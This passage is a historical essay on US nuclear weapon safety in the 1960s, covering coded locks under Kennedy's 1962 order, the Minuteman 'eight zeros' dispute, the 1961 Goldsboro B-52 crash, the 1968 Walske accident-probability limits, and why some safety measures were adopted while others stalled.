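4. Make sure that an organized group or a foreign power could not use a weapon it had seized.

Existing safeguards partly met the first aim, and he expected the locks to give "further and probably decisive protection" against an individual. He also thought they would deter military units from acting on their own. His review did not cover the legal question. The fourth aim could not yet be met because it required a weapon that would destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had developed such a mechanism.

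The Joint Committee had especially feared that an allied faction would seize the weapons, and the first generation of locks could only delay such a faction. That delay might still be useful if American troops could arrive in time.

Wiesner offered five programmes of increasing scope. Each row of the table includes the weapons in the rows above.

| Weapons to be locked | Total cost | Expected completion |
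|---|---|---|
| Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs on allied alert aircraft | $2.9 million | June 1963 |
| All weapons for allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | $8.1 million | October 1963 |
| Those British systems as well | $10.2 million | December 1963 |
| American forces' weapons in NATO, except those on American systems in Britain | $15.2 million | March 1964 |
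| The remaining American weapons in Britain, and those for carrier aircraft in European waters | $23.4 million | August 1964 |

Kennedy chose the last option, which applied the rule to American forces as well as to allies. This more than doubled the cost, to $23.4 million, which was still small for a programme covering every nuclear weapon in the NATO commands. He also told the AEC to urgently study more advanced locks.

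The hardware varied more than the order suggests. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get Sandia's electromechanical lock. On bombs that could not easily take it, technicians would temporarily fit a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. The plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and 8-inch nuclear shells, would go into safes that could destroy their contents. The Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon that a few infantrymen could operate, had no device because it was too small for the available locks. There was good reason to want one, since the weapon might be stationed close to the front.

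Kennedy's order also applied only to NATO, so it did not cover the alert fighter-bombers that Ellsberg had seen in South Korea, SAC's bombers in the United States, or Minuteman. Two of the three inquiries had therefore concerned weapons that would not get the new locks under the order.

The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme top priority for money and materials that March. But in the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), written in August, officials put off a decision on Minuteman until they had seen a report on whether a lock was feasible.

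### The case against the locks

The Joint Chiefs, quoted by Schlosser, had argued that no single device could be expected to increase both safety and readiness. Sandia disputed this in its 1961 report. The Chiefs judged the weapons in Europe adequately safe, given the operational requirements of the forces there.

Lemnitzer explained the military objection to the Joint Committee in September 1962. He accepted that the locks were useful in some areas, but said that communications in a nuclear war would be "tenuous" and that an explosion might destroy the headquarters that held the codes. American troops could then be left with weapons that did not work. In the transcript on the National Security Archive's site, he warned that a device hurried into service could in effect disarm the United States.

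Wiesner had already given a partial answer. If the forces in Europe were under any control at all, they would be waiting for an order to fire, and the code could travel with it. Suppose a message has a 90 per cent chance of getting through. If the order and the code travel separately and fail independently, both arrive 81 per cent of the time. If they are parts of one message, both arrive 90 per cent of the time. The code then reduces reliability very little, apart from the chance that the lock jams or somebody enters the number wrongly. Wiesner thought the mechanism was simple enough not to make the weapons less reliable, though Stevens recalls later trouble with its batteries and chargers.

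This answer fails for a commander with delegated authority. Eisenhower's instructions let certain commanders act when no order could reach them, but in that situation no code could reach them either, so a lock would prevent them from using that authority. Officials would have to either give these commanders the codes in advance, which weakens the lock, or leave them unable to retaliate after an attack on Washington.

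Wiesner allowed for any level of command to hold the code, including the American custodian at the site. In an emergency, the President could release the codes to the field and return to the arrangements of 1962. This made the locks easier to accept because they did not commit anyone to a particular degree of control. It also meant that the protection a lock gave depended on who had the code.

Lemnitzer also objected on grounds of trust. He saw no urgent need for locks on weapons held only by Americans, which foreigners had no chance of reaching. The Joint Committee, whose tour had started the push for locks, largely agreed with him. Holifield complained that the White House had gone further than the members intended by including weapons on American ships. The members supported the President's decision to develop the locks but worried about putting them into every system before anyone had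 experience of using them.

One reason for the difference was that the administration did not want to tell its allies that it trusted its own soldiers and not theirs. It had already withdrawn one type of bomb from American alert units in Europe after deciding not to give it to allied units. Holifield thought such uniformity foolish and contrary to the law, under which Congress was supposed to judge each country separately.

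But the case for locking American weapons did not depend on diplomacy. Iklé's study and Wiesner's first and third aims had concerned Americans. Ellsberg's major at Kunsan was a loyal officer who might have sent his pilots up because he believed it was his duty. Neither a guard against foreigners nor a psychiatric examination would have stopped him. A lock would have stopped his pilots from dropping the bombs, as long as he did not have the code.

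### The eight zeros

The best-known story about American nuclear codes concerns Minuteman. According to the National Park Service, Bruce Blair was in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974 and served as a launch officer. His crew controlled ten missiles and had backup responsibility for forty more. He later became a researcher and campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons.

Blair said that the secret number for unlocking the missiles was 00000000. *Launch Codes for Dummies* (2004) repeated the claim on Military.com in June 2004 and added that everyone at SAC knew. After more press stories, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether the Air Force had used this code from 1962 to 1977. The military answered that eight zeros had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

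Blair (2015) stood by his account and made it more precise. He wrote that, before 1977, a panel in the control centre had to be set to eight zeros before the crew turned their launch keys. The crews knew the number, and the missiles would not accept a launch command without it.

Blair had direct experience only from 1972 to 1974 and only in his own unit, so his evidence for the 1960s must come from other people or documents. His claim is especially doubtful for the start of the period if the lock was a permissive action link, since officials were still deciding in August 1963 whether Minuteman should have one. The panel may instead have belonged to the launch enable system, which grew out of Fletcher's work and did a similar job. The Air Force, however, had an obvious interest in denying the story, and its flat denial does little to explain why a former launch officer remembers the setting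 so clearly.

The two sides may also have meant different things by "code". If the panel's dials rested at zero and the Air Force had never issued a secret number, an official could say that no eight-zero code existed, while a crew member could say that he needed eight zeros showing to launch. This would reconcile the statements, but it would not mean that the panel gave any more protection against an unauthorized launch.

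If Blair is right about the zeros, a launch still needed officers in more than one control centre to turn their keys, but the crews faced no barrier that they could not remove themselves. Wiesner had offered releasing the number to the people in the field as an emergency option for Europe, and SAC would have made it permanent. In 2004 Blair recalled that the launch checklist required crews to make sure that no digit other than zero had been dialled into the panel by mistake. The checklist itself would be better evidence than his memory or the Air Force's denial.

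## The Goldsboro crash of 1961 and the numerical limits of 1968

On 24 January 1961, four days after Kennedy took office, a B-52 carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs broke up in the air over North Carolina. The bombs, of about four megatons each, fell near the town of Goldsboro. Neither exploded, and Sandia's engineers determined from the remains which safety devices had worked. Locks and two-person rules, which prevent people from misusing a nuclear weapon, offer no protection in this kind of accident.

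### What happened inside the two bombs

H. D. Bickelman of Sandia left Albuquerque that morning with a team from the Air Force, the AEC and Los Alamos. *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (Bickelman, 1961) describes what they found. The B-52 was on airborne alert when the crew of its tanker noticed fuel leaking from the right wing. The leak grew until the aircraft lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in two minutes. A wing, or part of one, came off at about 10,000 feet while the pilot was testing whether he could land. Five of the eight men aboard survived. They said that when they bailed out, both bombs were still in place and all the switches were at safe.

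Under the rules for airborne alert, crews flew with the two cockpit switches sealed at safe and with safing pins through each bomb's arming rods, which start the arming sequence when pulled out. Lanyards ran from the pins to the pilots' compartment so that the crew could remove the pins before an attack. As the aircraft twisted apart, the lanyards tightened and pulled the pins from both bombs, and the rods came out as well.

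From then on, the bomb in the rear bay behaved almost exactly as it would have in an attack. Its parachute opened, its timer ran to the end, its pressure switch closed and both its batteries came on. It landed upright, with its nose 18 inches deep in sandy soil. On impact a crush switch sent the signal to fire, according to a 1987 review by Richard Brodie of Sandia, quoted in *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013). The arm/safe switch was still open, and the bomb did not explode.

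The table sets out Bickelman's findings for both bombs.

| Device | Its job in an attack | Bomb that landed by parachute | Bomb that fell freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arming rods | Start the sequence at release | Out | Out |
| Low-voltage battery | Powers arming and fuzing | On | On |
| Parachute | Slows the fall | Opened | Did not open |
| Timer | Delays the later steps | Finished | Ran 12 to 15 seconds, then stopped at impact |
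| High-voltage battery | Powers the unit that fires the detonators | On | Off |
| Arm/safe switch | Lets power through to the firing circuit | Safe | Indicator showed ARM, but the contacts had not closed |

In the parachute bomb, a separate high-voltage switch was also in the safe position, and the valve that would have released tritium gas to boost the explosion had not fired. But Bickelman credited only the low-voltage arm/safe switch with preventing the explosion. The high-voltage switch and the valve presumably depended on power that the arm/safe switch blocked, and if so they gave no independent protection. Sandia's project leaders had disagreed in 1955 about whether a bomb needed one arm/safe switch or two, and the Mark 39 had one on its low-voltage side.

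A week after the crash, diggers found the first stage of the free-falling bomb about 20 feet underground. The timer had not finished, so the high-voltage battery never came on. Bickelman estimated from the timer that the rods had come out at 2,000 to 3,000 feet. This is consistent with an object dropped from rest, which falls about 2,300 feet in 12 seconds, but he warned that nobody knew how fast the bomb was moving when the rods came out.

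Some later accounts got these details wrong. According to Brodie's review, the breakup pulled the pin from only one bomb, and the conventional explosive in the other detonated on impact. People at the site had at first assumed there was such a detonation because the bomb left a crater nine feet across, but the excavation ruled it out by finding all the parts inside the hole. The historian Chuck Hansen, in *Information Supplied by Nuclear Weapons Historian Chuck Hansen*, describes the bombs as lacking a nuclear capsule, but they had none because their cores were built in.

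### The switch that read ARM

When the diggers recovered the free-falling bomb's arm/safe switch, its indicator read ARM, which has led some writers to think the bomb nearly exploded. Trench Art's *Too Damn Close*, a newsletter article, suggests that only damage to the switch's contacts prevented an explosion.

Bickelman reported that when Sandia's engineers opened the switch, they found that the wafers carrying the contacts had broken away from the shaft meant to turn them. He wrote that all the evidence indicated the contacts had never moved to ARM, and he concluded that the switch was at safe when the bomb left the aircraft. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), Sandia's other report that month, by J. M. de Montmollin and W. R. Hoagland, attributed the ARM reading to the shock of landing, which turned the indicator drum.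 The bomb had no high-voltage power, so it could not have detonated even if the contacts had been intact and in the ARM position.

Daniel Ellsberg, who said he had seen a classified document about the crash, made the subtler claim that every kind of safety device had failed on at least one of the two bombs. This is true only if a false indicator reading counts as a failure of the switch. The two bombs also landed very differently. A parachute gave one of them time to complete its sequence and protected its switch from the impact that turned the other bomb's indicator.

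The free-falling bomb is still a reason for concern because the crash moved part of its safety device in a way the device was not designed to move. The parachute bomb's safety had depended on the same kind of device.

### How near the parachute bomb came

Bickelman argued that the design worked. He wrote that the safety features of both bombs "behaved in a normal manner" and that every Sandia component had performed as expected for a bomb released on the safe setting. Hansen thought the crash very dangerous and knew of no accident that had come closer to a full nuclear explosion, but he held that the bomb could not have fired, because the commander had not armed it and the aircraft's breakup had not moved the switch. Dietrich Schroeer of the University of North Carolina doubted that either bomb could have exploded by accident.

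Parker Jones, who supervised the nuclear weapons safety department at Sandia, took the opposite view in a 1969 memorandum, according to Vermont Public's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013). He corrected a popular account that had exaggerated the bomb's yield but agreed with its main point, writing that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the country and a catastrophe. He concluded that the bomb was not safe enough for airborne alert. Hancock (2021), in the National Archives article *Brush with Catastrophe*, combines both views, saying that the bomb performed as designed and that a single switch stopped it.

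Popular accounts tend to count failed safety devices, but they disagree even about the four that Jones listed. According to The Commercial Dispatch's *U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961* (2013), one did not work in the air and the aircraft's breakup defeated two more. Bateman writes in *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"* that two did not work in the air and one failed during the fall. Arms Control Wonk's *Ghosts in the Machine* (2013) reports only that three of the four failed. The physicist Ralph Lapp had written in the early 1960s that five of six interlocks failed, and McNamara later told reporters that the bomb went through all but one of "six or seven steps". *Brush with Catastrophe?*, a web history from 2000, records both claims, along with Ellsberg's and Schroeer's.

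The totals differ because the writers counted different things. A battery is a step in the sequence but hardly a safety device, and a device meant to protect a bomb on the ground has not failed if it does nothing in the air. In every version the same switch was the last protection, so the danger depended on how likely a crash was to close it.

McNamara told defence and State Department officials privately in January 1963 that "literally the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion in crashes in North Carolina and Texas. Wellerstein quotes the notes of the meeting. McNamara had a reason to stress the danger, because he was arguing against letting commanders use nuclear weapons without the President's approval. But what he described was possible. A 28-volt signal moved the switch, and an aircraft breaking up is full of torn cables, some of them live.

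In an internal Sandia film that Wellerstein transcribed, an engineer says that switches of this kind had operated by mistake in "30-some incidents". Suppose that there were 30 incidents among 1,000 bombs over ten years, and that each went unnoticed for a week. A bomb picked at a random moment would then have had about a 1 in 17,000 chance of being armed already. That chance is small, but the incidents provide little evidence of how often a crash would close a switch that was open at takeoff.

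A few weeks after Goldsboro, another B-52 crashed near Yuba City, California, carrying Mark 39s that Sandia had since modified. One bomb's low-voltage battery activated even though its arm/safe switch was set to safe. The Defense Atomic Support Agency, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *1961 Goldsboro B-52 crash*, thought a short circuit in a cable had probably carried current around the switch. This was much less serious than Goldsboro because the current activated only a battery. But it is the best evidence for Jones and McNamara's position, since it means a crash could bypass an open switch without closing it.

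### Why the earlier estimates missed the danger

In 1958 the Joint Chiefs reasoned that an accident was a negligible risk because a sealed-pit weapon needed "four separate control mechanisms" to operate before it could explode. An officer briefing Eisenhower that August said the probability "approaches zero". Both statements are in documents the National Security Archive published. Carlson's 1959 study for Sandia put the risk of a spontaneous detonation, excluding human error, at 1 in 100 million.

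Carlson's figure covered only spontaneous explosions, so the Goldsboro crash did not disprove it, but the crash showed that much of the danger lay outside the calculation. The pressure switch, timer and batteries in the parachute bomb all worked as they were designed to after a release, so perfect components would have carried the bomb just as far through its arming sequence. The pins were supposed to stay in until the crew decided to attack, but the lanyard pulled them out as the aircraft broke up.

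Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards at once. Suppose a bomb has an arm/safe switch and three devices that operate at release, and each of the four has a 1 in 1,000 chance of operating when it should not during a 24-hour alert flight. If these failures are independent rather than sharing a cause, the chance of all four on one flight is 1 in a trillion.

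RAND's crash rate for the B-52 was once in 20,000 flight hours, or once in about 830 such flights. If one crash in ten released the bomb in nearly the normal way and operated the three release devices together, this would happen on about 1 flight in 8,300. The last column assumes 10,000 flights a year.

| Assumption | Chance of detonation per flight | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| All four devices fail independently | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 100 million |
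| A breakup operates three together, and the arm/safe switch fails independently | 1 in 8.3 million | 1 in 830 |
| A breakup operates three together and closes the arm/safe switch 1 time in 20 | 1 in 170,000 | 1 in 17 |

All of these inputs except the crash rate are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. Better components would greatly improve the first row but barely change the third. Adding a fourth or fifth release device would not help the third row either, because the same breakup would operate it too.

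The crash also offers a rough test of the limits proposed in 1957. The main goal was to keep each weapon's chance of accidental explosion, from all causes, below 1 in 10 million over its life. Across 30,000 weapons with ten-year lives, this allows 0.003 accidental explosions in ten years. If an accident like Goldsboro happens once in ten years, the last switch may fail in no more than 3 such accidents in 1,000, even if nothing else goes wrong. The looser limit for ready weapons, applied to 3,000 of them, would allow 6 failures in 100 such accidents. Nobody in 1961 had the data to say whether the switch met either figure.

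After the crash, Sandia recommended speeding up a modification, already under way, that removed the lanyards. General Power had complained about them in February 1959, though he wanted an arrangement that would work better for his crews.

### The Walske letter

On 14 March 1968 Carl Walske, the Defense Department's senior official for atomic energy, issued a letter setting new standards for the probability of premature detonation. Stevens reprints the letter in his history and dates the work behind it to 1967 and 1968, so the work began before a B-52 crashed near Thule in January 1968, though the crash must have made it more urgent.

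The main change was to separate normal from abnormal environments. A normal environment is one the weapon must come through in working order, such as storage, transport, or waiting on an alert aircraft. In an abnormal environment, such as a fire or a crash, the weapon only has to stay safe, so designers can let it destroy its own ability to fire.

The letter set three limits, and each is the probability of something different.

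| Limit | What has to happen first | What must then be unlikely | Highest permitted chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal environments | The weapon goes through its whole life without an accident | Component failures cause a nuclear detonation | 1 in 1 billion per weapon life |
| Abnormal environments | The weapon is in an accident | Component failures cause a nuclear detonation | 1 in 1 million per accident |
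| One-point safety | The high explosive goes off at a single point | The nuclear yield exceeds the equivalent of four pounds of TNT | 1 in 1 million per such event |

The limits for normal and abnormal environments apply before the weapon receives its arming signals. The abnormal limit does not account for how often accidents happen, so a command that flies more bombers can have more accidents, and more total risk, even if every weapon meets the limit.

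The one-point limit covers the weapon's explosive and nuclear parts but not its wiring. It also applies to each weapon separately. Los Alamos scientists had worried since 1960 that one weapon going off might set off others nearby, on the same bomber or in the same bunker. They named this problem POPCORN. A 1975 letter to the AEC still said that "there may be a problem", according to the National Security Archive.

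Brodie's review instead describes the 1968 standard as a yearly risk of no more than 1 in a million for a stockpile of 10,000 weapons or more. The two versions are consistent. At 1 in a billion per weapon lifetime, 10,000 weapons have a combined risk of 1 in 100,000 over their lives, which is 1 in a million a year if a weapon lasts ten years. The limit for accidents gives the same yearly figure if there is one accident a year. Officials may have chosen the numbers this way.

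Walske's standards were much stricter than those of 1957. For component failure in a weapon above 10 kilotons, the new limit was 10 times stricter in storage and 2,000 times stricter on alert. It was also the same for every yield, so it no longer depended on the 1957 curve of natural disasters.

The next table applies both sets of limits to a stockpile of 30,000 weapons above 10 kilotons, roughly the number the United States had in 1967. It assumes that weapons last ten years, that a tenth are ready for use, and that there are two accidents a year, each involving one weapon.

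| Limit | Applied to | Permitted rate of accidental detonation |
|---|---|---|
| 1957, component failure in storage | 27,000 weapons | Once in 37,000 years |
| 1957, component failure when ready | 3,000 weapons | Once in 1,700 years |
| 1968, normal environments | 30,000 weapons | Once in 330,000 years |
| 1968, abnormal environments | 2 accidents a year | Once in 500,000 years |

Together the 1968 limits allow about one accidental detonation in 200,000 years, but that figure depends heavily on what counts as an accident. According to Schlosser, a Sandia study later found that at least 1,200 weapons had been involved in significant accidents and incidents between 1950 and March 1968, about 66 a year. If each of these weapons went through an abnormal environment, the limit for such environments would allow about one detonation in 15,000 years.

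The 1968 limits do not cover human error or deliberate misuse. They are easier to enforce on a designer than the 1957 analyst's limit for all causes, but they cover less of the danger.

### Numbers that no test can reach

In 1959 the laboratory heads had objected that no test could prove such figures, and their objection applied with more force to the limits of 1968. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon design met the limit for accidents, Sandia would have had to put about 3 million weapons through crashes and fires without a nuclear explosion. Testing the limit for normal environments to the same confidence would have required 3 billion weapon lifetimes without one.

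An engineer also has to decide which accidents to test for, because a weapon can meet all its requirements and still be unsafe in an accident they don't mention. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* reproduces a table of ten air-delivered weapons and the abnormal environments named in their requirements. The narrowest requirements named only fire, while the broadest covered shock, the crash of an F-4 fighter, flying fragments, nuclear radiation, lightning and flooding.

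The Minuteman accident of December 1964 was of this kind. Technicians at a silo in South Dakota removed and replaced a fuse several times, which set off a small rocket that knocked the warhead off the missile. The warhead fell 75 feet to the silo floor. The investigators found no reason to think any of the warhead's electrical parts had operated. They worried more about the recovery, because static electricity from the crane might have reached a damaged warhead.

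Sandia responded by making a weapon's safety depend on very few parts, because hundreds of components may burn, melt or short together unpredictably in a severe accident. The engineers put the parts that fire the detonators in an exclusion region, behind a barrier that keeps electricity out. Power can enter only through strong links, switches designed to keep the circuit open during fire and impact. Inside the barrier they placed a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to work and that fails early in a fire. The weapon should then be inoperable before the heat can damage the strong links.

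One strong link responds to a signal that the crew intends to use the weapon, and the other responds to the motion of a real release or launch. The *Interim Development Report B61-6,8 Bombs* has a separate fault tree for each link and one for the whole electrical system. A fault tree starts with the event that engineers want to prevent and traces back every combination of faults that could lead to it. According to Stevens, the method reached Sandia in the mid-1960s.

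This makes the proof manageable. If each of the two strong links lets power through in at most 1 accident in 1,000, and they fail independently, both will fail in at most 1 accident in a million. About 3,000 tests without a failure would support the figure for each link, and engineers can test a switch in a furnace without destroying a whole bomb.

The calculation still multiplies two probabilities, the step where the earlier estimates went wrong, so Sandia had to design the links to fail independently. It used different mechanisms for them and relied on the weak link when heat threatened both. A release like the one at Goldsboro remains a difficult case because the motion of the fall might close one strong link, just as it closed the Mark 39's pressure switch. Safety would then depend on the other strong link, which would be much harder to close by accident because it needs a long pattern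 of pulses, whereas a stray 28 volts might have turned the Mark 39's arm/safe switch.

The letter set requirements for new weapons, but thousands of older ones stayed in service. In the mid-1970s a formal review of the stockpile found that nobody could predict how likely these weapons were to detonate in some abnormal environments. According to the National Security Archive's account of Brodie's review, engineers could not show by analysis "how 'unsafe' a weapon was". Senior officials reasoned that because no weapon had ever exploded by accident, it was acceptable to study the problem further and wait for better weapons to replace the old ones.

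## Which recommendations were adopted, when and why

Walske's 1968 letter made limits on the risk of accidental detonation standard, nearly thirteen years after an Army study first proposed them. SAC's bombers got a second arming switch more quickly, about two years after Quarles asked for a study of weapon safety. The table compares six of the main measures.

| Measure | First known proposal | Who objected | Adoption | Immediate trigger |
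|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing devices | Donald Cotter of Sandia, 1955 | Army designers at Picatinny Arsenal, and some of Sandia's own project groups | 1958 for the first long-range missile warheads, 1959 for warheads bound for Europe | A warning about sabotage from the Air Force study group, January 1958 |
| Second bomber switch | Carl Carlson's study at Sandia, 1957 to 1959 | Nobody known, though the services at first refused to pay for the new control box that went with it | 1959 | Carlson's findings, soon after loaded bombers went on alert |
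| Personnel screening | John Rawlings of the Air Force, about 1957 or 1958, and Iklé, October 1958 | Nobody known | In some form by 1960 | Unclear |
| Two-person rule | Rawlings and Iklé, as above | Nobody known | Late 1950s, and in use by October 1961 | Unclear |
| Coded locks | Iklé, October 1958 | The Joint Chiefs of Staff | 6 June 1962, for weapons in NATO commands | The Joint Committee's tour of European bases, late 1960 |
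| Numerical limits | Army study, June 1955 | The heads of the three weapons laboratories, 1959 | 14 March 1968, as a common standard | Walske's worry about how people would read the older limits |

Each adoption date is the date of either the order or the first installation. Stevens knew of no procedure for checking that the services had promptly installed a safety modification in their weapons. The next operational review would show whether they had, but it could be years away.

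### Proposals that went nowhere

Each measure in the table was proposed in a study or design discussion before the government adopted it. This supports the claim that the studies set the agenda, but less than it seems to, because the table omits proposals that failed or were scaled back. Fletcher's committee thought an officer beside each Minuteman silo would be the best protection, but settled for a switch in the control centre. Few users adopted Carlson's locked connector cap.

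The clearest failure to get a recommendation adopted followed an accident in January 1966, when a B-52 collided with its tanker over Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosive in two of the bomber's four bombs went off and scattered plutonium. An Air Force committee under the physicist Edward Teller of Livermore recommended fitting every nuclear bomb with a mechanical device to reduce the risk of a nuclear yield in an accident, if a study showed this to be feasible. Livermore produced a candidate design by December. Jack Howard, who had just returned to Sandia after serving as the Pentagon's senior atomic energy official, wrote to Teller in March 1967 to urge caution. He thought the design mixed protection against accidents with protection against misuse, which Sandia had always kept separate. The laboratories briefed an Air Force group on possible improvements in the spring of 1968,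 but they still disagreed about the design, and Stevens knew of no commitment that followed.

Working hardware helped a recommendation get adopted. According to Stevens, many American research groups produced concepts and many manufacturers filled contracts, but few organizations connected the two. He says Sandia tried to show that a device worked before any user had asked for it. Stevens is praising his own employer, but the history of the coded lock supports his account, since the Joint Committee had hardware behind its 1960 proposal and Iklé had none behind his in 1958.

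### What moved each measure

Analysts' arguments had the most effect on the adoption of sensing devices. The Air Force study group's warning prompted Sandia to add them, though the Army never accepted the case for them. Iklé's argument for locks had almost no effect, and the services were still resisting them four years later.

Quarles was the most important patron. He prompted both the Klee committee and Carlson's study, and so contributed to the bomber switch and to the reviews that produced the warning about sabotage. He died in May 1959, but the Defense Department extended the reviews to all the services a year later, which suggests that they no longer depended on him. The sensing devices also had a patron in Sigmund Schwartz, Sandia's executive vice president, who took a personal interest in the programme. Project groups resented the programme, and Stevens recalls that no department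 wanted to take the blame if it failed.

Pressure from Congress and the White House was decisive in getting the locks adopted. Without the Joint Committee's tour and Kennedy's order, the services would probably have kept relying on guards, as some official study groups recommended.

Politics also affected the numerical limits, though less visibly. A typical requirement in the 1960s set the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation at 1 in a million without specifying whether this meant per weapon, per year or per accident. Sandia's engineers had meant it per accident. A critic could read it as per weapon, which would give a stockpile of 10,000 weapons a 1 in 100 chance of a detonation, and Walske thought no politician could accept that. He removed the ambiguity in his letter. He also wrote that, after informal discussions with laboratory staff, the Pentagon did not expect the new limits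 to lengthen weapon development or raise its cost. This may be why the laboratories did not repeat their 1959 objection. They had also always been willing to accept a numerical goal for malfunctions, and the limits covered only malfunctions.

No accident directly triggered any of the six measures. Accidents mostly affected how quickly the services installed what engineers had already designed. The Goldsboro crash of January 1961 is the best example. Sandia's answer to the Klee committee had led to a modification of the Mark 39 that would have made the bomb respond better to a crash, but by then, nearly four years after the committee reported, the Air Force had still not finished installing it. After the crash, Stevens writes, the Air Force took the remaining bombs of that type off alert and stored them until the work was complete.

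Accidents also helped end SAC's airborne alert. The Air Force cut back the flights after Palomares and stopped them after the crash at Thule. But Stevens reports that officials had already found the flights expensive, and less important because missiles on land and in submarines could cover the urgent targets. The crashes might have had less effect if the flights had still seemed essential.

### Who thought of the two-person rule

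The origins of personnel screening and the two-person rule are harder to trace because nobody is known to have opposed either measure, and disputes leave more records. In one part of his history, Stevens calls the thinking of Rawlings, an early member of the Air Force study group, "crucial" to both the Human Reliability Program and the two-person rule. In another, he says that Iklé's work led "in part" to the Human Reliability Program. He does not connect Iklé's work with the two-person rule, although Iklé recommended two-person control.

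Delfred Olson, who credited Rawlings, sat in the same study group and may have overstated his colleague's role. Rawlings also argued only in general terms that human discipline should count as part of a weapon's safety, whereas RAND proposed specific measures.

Rawlings probably came first, because the Air Force group began work well over a year before RAND's memorandum appeared. But the two men may not have reached their views independently. Carlson was in contact with both Iklé and the group's chairman, and Iklé visited Sandia, next door to the group's base, so ideas could easily have passed in either direction.

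The regulations would help to settle the matter, but Stevens gives neither a number nor a date for the first one on either subject. The dates have to come from other evidence:

- On 10 June 1960 the Defense Department required "positive measures" against deliberate misuse and allowed these to be procedures.
- In September 1960 Schelling wrote about personnel screening as something that both superpowers already did.
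- In September 1961 Fletcher's committee discussed whether the two-person rule was strong enough for Minuteman, so the rule was by then the normal standard.
- In October 1961 Sandia listed the two-person rule among the protections in use. The National Security Archive describes Sandia as recommending the rule, and both could be true if some units followed it and others did not.

The encyclopedia entry *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* also dates the two-person rule to the late 1950s, but presents it as part of a civilian effort to take back control from the military. This is hard to reconcile with Stevens's account, in which serving officers did much of the early thinking. Kennedy's 1962 order for coded locks covered only weapons in NATO commands, so the entry is too broad in saying that most American nuclear weapons received them that year.

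Later versions of the rules are easier to find. The Department of Defense's *DoD 3150.2-M* (1996), a manual on nuclear weapon safety, lists Directive 5210.42 of May 1993 as the directive on the personnel reliability programme. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104* (2013), the two-person rule is meant to prevent a lone individual from performing "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". The rule therefore guards against both mistakes and misuse, which may be one reason people with different worries supported it.

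An Air Force regulation from before October 1958 would strengthen the case for Rawlings and his colleagues. Orders from the following weeks would support Iklé's story that General LeMay acted on the RAND study at once. Without either, the most plausible account is that officers at Kirtland already had the principle, and that RAND gave generals in Washington a detailed version and a reason to hurry. If so, persuasion, some of it from within the Air Force, explains these two measures better than an accident or political pressure does.

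### The people who bear the cost

The objectors in the table would all have been directly affected by the measures they opposed. Army designers worried about their adaption kit, the services about their budgets, the Joint Chiefs about readiness, and the laboratory heads about a requirement they could never prove they had met.

Screening and the two-person rule also took up men and time. But the services wrote these rules themselves and could adjust them or allow exceptions, whereas a commander who lacks the code for a lock cannot make an exception. The 2013 instruction, for example, lets personnel break the two-person rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the security of a weapon, though a war exercise does not count as an emergency.

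This explains more than whether a measure was a rule or a device, because the services accepted several devices. Stevens points out that a safety switch should close as late as possible, once the weapon is irrevocably on its way. A coded lock should open as soon as the right authority has given permission, so that the weapon is ready in time. A sensing device therefore requires no action from a commander, because the launch itself closes the switch. With a lock, he has to wait for a message from someone else. The second bomber switch was also easy for SAC to accept, because SAC's own crew operated it.

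The Navy went further, and for many years its safety officials insisted that nuclear weapons on ships have a part that the local commander could remove and keep until it was time to use the weapon. This made the weapons slower to use but left control with the Navy's own officer. The Navy dropped the requirement for submarine missiles, where the delay was unacceptable.

Even adopted safety measures were not always used. The B61-5 was the first bomb with Sandia's newer safety hardware, which needed a special signal before the bomb could arm. The old F-4 fighters that carried it in Europe could not send the signal in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send it as late as possible, when they entered the lock code. The Air Force instead bypassed the safety switch when it loaded the bomb, so the aircraft stood on alert without one of the two main protections. Rules that the services ran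 themselves could also go unfollowed, as Stevens found when he checked who was receiving the restricted manuals.

The laboratories did not welcome criticism of themselves either. In the 1960s Tom Brumleve, an engineer at Sandia's Livermore branch, wrote a memorandum titled "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety". He argued that Sandia was not serious, citing how many more people assessed the reliability of weapons than their safety. Managers recalled the memorandum and put a single copy in a permanent file. Stevens thought it unfair and feared that Sandia's competitors would use it. But it caused enough debate that in February 1968 Howard, by then a vice president, held what Stevens believes was Sandia's first management review of nuclear safety. Sandia created a nuclear safety department that July.

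Cotter's career is a reason to give more weight to people's jobs, and less to what they knew, in explaining which recommendations were adopted. He proposed sensing devices in 1955 and helped turn Sandia's switch into a lock. By 1974 he was a senior Pentagon official. That year Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, signed a letter saying that seven types of air-delivered weapon had safety problems and needed to be modified or retired. Sandia's engineers supported the case in a briefing, using a board of burned and crushed weapon parts. According to the National Security Archive, Cotter and other defence officials reacted angrily because they took the briefing as a challenge to their management of the stockpile. Officials mostly delayed acting on the warning.

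Outside pressure eventually led to restrictions on one later weapon, the W69 warhead on a short-range missile that B-52s carried. Senior officials avoided questions about the warhead's safety until Senator John Glenn took an interest, laboratory directors testified to Congress and the *Washington Post* reported the problem. In 1990 Defense Secretary Richard Cheney permanently banned crews from loading the missile on alert bombers in peacetime.

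### How historians explain the services

The political scientist Peter Feaver treats nuclear control as a problem of civil-military relations in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). He argues that officers worry more about a weapon failing to work when ordered, while civilians worry more about it going off without an order. His account fits the dispute over coded locks very well, but it is less useful for explaining the two-person rule, which officers helped to invent, or the numerical limits, where the objectors were civilians.

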